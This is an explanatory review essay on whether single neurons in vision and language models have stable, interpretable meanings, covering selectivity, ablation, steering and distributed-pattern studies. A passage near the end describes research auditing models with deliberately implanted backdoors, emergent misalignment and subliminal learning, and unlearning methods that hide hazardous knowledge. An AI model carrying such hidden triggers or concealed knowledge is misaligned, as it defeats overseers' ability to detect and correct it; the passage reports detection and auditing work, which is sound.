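Some units did behave consistently. For each unit, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided sentences into five bands by activity and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent as activity rose. This happened for 23–30% of unit-word combinations within a single collection and for 1.9% in all four. If the order of the bands were random and the collections independent, fewer than one combination in ten million would show this pattern in all four. So BERT had some directions with a stable meaning, but far fewer than we would infer from any one collection.

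testingthewaters made a similar argument in November 2026 about the new research on neurons. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what a model will do in situations that nobody has tested, so an explanation that works on familiar text may fail where people need it most. The post proposes tests on five kinds of text:

- prompts with a new pattern that the model has to learn on the spot, such as observations from a randomly generated decision problem
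- random words strung together
- "glitch" tokens, which are strings that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

It also suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would. The post reports no tests, so it identifies a gap in the evidence without showing that the explanations fail.

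A neuron's usual interpretation could still be right for ordinary prose even if the neuron behaved differently on random words. Bolukbasi and colleagues allow for this with the idea of a dataset-level concept, a direction that has a consistent meaning only in the region that one kind of text occupies. On this view, a description of a unit should include the range of inputs on which it was tested.

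Triggers that seem unrelated do not prove that a unit is polysemantic either, because they may share something the researcher has missed. The neuron that responds to both a password cracker and a Gospel looks polysemantic if one examines only its triggers, but it promotes "John" in both cases.

### From what activates a unit to what it does

If a unit responds only to cars, one would expect the network to use it to recognise cars. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a version of this idea in image classifiers. For each unit, they computed

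class selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂),

where μ₁ is the unit's mean activity for the class that excites it most and μ₂ is its mean activity for all the other classes. The result is 1 if the unit is active for only one class and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network became.

Selective units were not especially important. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095. In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so deleting more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activity, lowered class selectivity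 while making networks more robust to deletions. They suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful.

Class selectivity is closer to a measure of sparsity than of how related a unit's classes are. A unit that responds equally to two of ten classes and to no others scores 0.8, whether the classes are cats and dogs or cats and cars. A unit can also have a single meaning without being selective for a class. For example, a wheel detector would respond to cars, lorries and aeroplanes. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study selectivity for features, so their results may not apply to it.

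Averaging the damage over all classes also understates the importance of selective units. Suppose deleting one unit raises the loss by 0.5 on one of ten classes, and deleting another raises it by 0.1 on every class. The first deletion raises the average loss by 0.05 and the second by 0.1, so the selective unit seems half as important even though one class depends on it heavily. Redundancy can also hide a unit's role, since deleting one of two units that do the same job may have no effect.

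Later studies qualified the result. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2018) used another measure of importance and found that importance was strongly related to class selectivity in early layers but less so in deeper ones. In a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the two were not consistently correlated. The relationship therefore depends on the network, the layer and the measure of importance.

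Leavitt and Morcos argued in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that deleting single units shows what happens to a network that has already learned to rely on them, but not whether the network had to learn selective units. They therefore trained networks with a term in the loss that discouraged class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises the results as showing that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that learning it can make them worse.

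This is good evidence against the assumption that a network works because it has selective units, but it isn't evidence that the selective units in an ordinary network do something other than what they appear to do. Even if a network could spread a function across many units, a selective unit in an existing network may still perform that function.

More recent work on language models shows more clearly how a feature's triggers can differ from its effects. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt when the researchers multiplied its activity by a negative number. When the prompt asked for the colour of a sapphire, for example, three features looked possibly related to blue, judging by the words they promoted,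 but the texts that activated one of them were not specific to blue. Because the researchers chose groups in which only one feature worked, the experiment doesn't show how often features with similar descriptions have different effects.

A unit's output can also have different effects at different strengths. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) studied steering vectors, patterns that researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained a single vector to steer a model on four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered the model on one task but whose sum steered it on an unrelated task.

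A neuron always writes a multiple of the same output weights, but these experiments show that the same direction can mean different things at different strengths or in different combinations. They do not show that ordinary neurons behave this way, because Hewitt trained the vectors to have this property. Hewitt also acknowledges that steering by simple addition often works well.

### Using neurons to detect and steer

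If researchers understand what neurons respond to and what they do, they should be able to choose useful neurons from their descriptions alone. Shone and Dunlap tested this in the second part of their study. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and J-lens readings of their outputs. Using the neurons required no further training or labelled examples, unlike most tools for these purposes.

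The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The descriptions were therefore accurate enough to find relevant neurons. The classifiers may have done better because they can combine weak evidence from many units, or because their labels specify exactly what counts as harmful.

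Detection depends on what activates a neuron, while steering depends on what the neuron adds to the model's activity. When Shone and Dunlap added neurons' output weights to that activity, they could steer the model's behaviour about as well as with trained methods. This is stronger evidence about function than a list of inputs that activate a neuron, because the researchers intervened on the model and observed the result. But Hewitt's experiments suggest that a vector that works at one strength may not have the same effect at another.

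Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons in models before and after fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower set of examples. They studied models with deliberately implanted problems, including:

- backdoors, where a particular trigger switches on a hidden behaviour
- emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely
- subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output

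The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and fine-tuning tended to reuse functions that neurons already had. This partly answers the concern about data sets, because the interpretations remained useful after the models changed. However, the interpretations were not tested on glitch tokens or random words.

In the last set of experiments, Shone and Dunlap tested "unlearning" methods, which aim to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. A model's failure to answer questions is therefore weak evidence that it has lost the information.

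These successes support the interpretations of the chosen neurons as a group. They don't show that every description is correct, because a few badly described neurons might make little difference to a detector that uses several neurons. The chosen neurons also had descriptions that looked relevant to the task, and such neurons may be easier to interpret than most.

### Meaning in patterns over many units

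Accurate descriptions of every unit might still leave out information that only the pattern of activity across units carries. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identified the neurons that mattered most for a language model's safety and for its helpfulness. The two sets overlapped significantly, while the neurons for abilities such as reasoning were distinct. When the researchers activated the shared neurons as helpfulness training does, the model became less safe, and when they activated them as safety training does, it became less helpful. Calling one of these units a "safety neuron" would be misleading, because whether the model favors safety or helpfulness depends on how active that unit is in combination with the others. Even so, the activity of the safety neurons was enough to predict whether a response would be harmful before the model had written it.

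Some philosophers defend holism, the view that words mean what they do partly because of their relations to other words. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that language models embody a holist picture of meaning. They represent words as points in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. On the version Grindrod defends, two models represent a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both, regardless of its position in each space.

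If a word's meaning is determined by its neighbours in the space, rotating the whole space leaves that meaning unchanged, even though it can make monosemantic units polysemantic. A unit's polysemanticity would then reflect the choice of axes rather than what the words mean.

Sparse autoencoders suggest an alternative to holism, in which a word's meaning is a combination of basic features. "King", for example, might combine "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Grindrod takes this challenge seriously but argues that holism still holds, provided the features are countable.

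Single units may be interpretable even if holism is true. Latitude has a clear meaning, even though it does not identify a city by itself and a city's location matters mainly in relation to other places. Holism about words therefore undermines the idea that one unit could contain the whole meaning of "king", but not the idea that a unit could represent masculinity.

Experiments with people compare single units and patterns more directly. In *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), Colin and colleagues studied 80 neurons in the image classifier ResNet-50. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and described the layer's activity for those images as a sum of a few patterns, each spread over many units. They then chose the pattern that was strongest for the most images.

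Colin and colleagues recruited 560 people for three experiments and analysed the responses of 393. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated either a neuron or a pattern and nine that activated it only weakly, then chose which of two further images belonged with the strongly activating ones. They were more accurate with patterns than with single neurons in all three experiments, including the second, where the researchers tried to match the categories in the two sets so that people couldn't solve the task just by noticing, say, that one set contained monkeys. The advantage was larger in deeper layers.

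Removing a pattern also usually lowered the network's output score for an image more than removing a neuron did. This is partly expected, because removing a pattern alters many units at once.

The comparison of readability has a similar weakness. The method fits its patterns to images that already excite the neuron and selects the most common one. If a neuron responds to cats and cars, the method may pick out the cats, which are easier to recognise as a group. This shows that a pattern can be purer than a neuron, but it may leave out much of what the neuron does. Colin and colleagues also stress that their task measures how visually coherent a set of images is, which is only a loose proxy for whether people understand the feature. The result may also not apply to networks with better-trained deep layers, because InceptionV1's last layer became much more interpretable when Cammarata improved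 the architecture.

### The case for interpreting single units

Interpreting a unit can be useful even if other units carry the same feature. In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) argues that language models use both distributed and nearly discrete codes. Boleda counts a code as nearly discrete if a small part of the network has a causal and interpretable role in handling a single piece of linguistic information, though other parts may also contribute.

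This mixture would suit language, which has some fairly sharp distinctions and many fuzzy ones. English grammar requires "a student is", not "a student are", while the difference between "fast" and "swift" is hard to state as a rule. Nonlinear functions let networks represent both. The sigmoid, for instance, changes smoothly for inputs near zero but acts almost like a switch for large positive or negative inputs.

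Boleda's best examples come from grammar. In a 2019 experiment by Bau and colleagues on a translation network, changing the activity of one neuron changed a French verb from the past tense to the present. Changing another turned a Spanish phrase from feminine to masculine. Some neurons for grammatical properties also recur in separately trained versions of the same model, so they are unlikely to be accidents of initialisation. These examples support interpreting single units as representing some grammatical properties, but Boleda does not expect all meanings to be represented this way.

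A study of BERT found a similar mixture by comparing single units with whole layers. Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, predicted how differently the model would respond to two sentences from the grammatical features on which they differ. In its simplest form, the model of the distance D between two responses is

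D² = sum of the weights of the features on which the sentences differ.

If clause type has a weight of 4 and tense has a weight of 1, "He smiles" and "Who smiled?" have a predicted D² of 5. The researchers fitted such weights to each layer and each unit separately. If a unit represents only tense, a model with a large weight for tense will predict its activity well. If tense is spread over many units, a model of the whole layer will do much better than a model of any single unit.

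Jalouzot and colleagues report that different units in BERT's middle layers respond to different features. In the fifth of its twelve layers, for example, they found groups of units that each specialised in one feature. These units are residual-stream coordinates, like Bolukbasi and colleagues' unit 221, so residual-stream axes can line up with features even though they don't have to.

However, the choice of sentences could exaggerate this specialisation. Jalouzot and colleagues generated their sentences from hand-written grammars that vary only a limited set of features. A unit that responded to both the past tense and medical vocabulary would seem to respond only to the past tense if none of the sentences were about medicine.

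Tigges and colleagues defend interpreting single neurons by describing three ways it could have failed. Neurons might rarely have had an identifiable role of their own, they might have responded strongly to inputs too varied for any short description, or descriptions might have been too vague to predict their activity. The tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are evidence against all three, at least for strong activations. The small circuits for subject-verb agreement that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B also support interpreting single neurons.

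Another reason to start with neurons is that an autoencoder's latents reflect its own training objective as well as the original model. Cammarata argues that researchers should study the network's own units and connections unless these prove too tangled to understand. But neurons may not be the right units for every question. inneratom-ai found that a large model still needs a great many neurons for each token, and some information may be easier to express as a pattern across neurons.

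The disagreement is also narrower than the terms "single units" and "whole patterns" suggest. Tigges and colleagues do not claim that every neuron means one thing, and their descriptions of single neurons already depend on how those neurons connect to the rest of the network.
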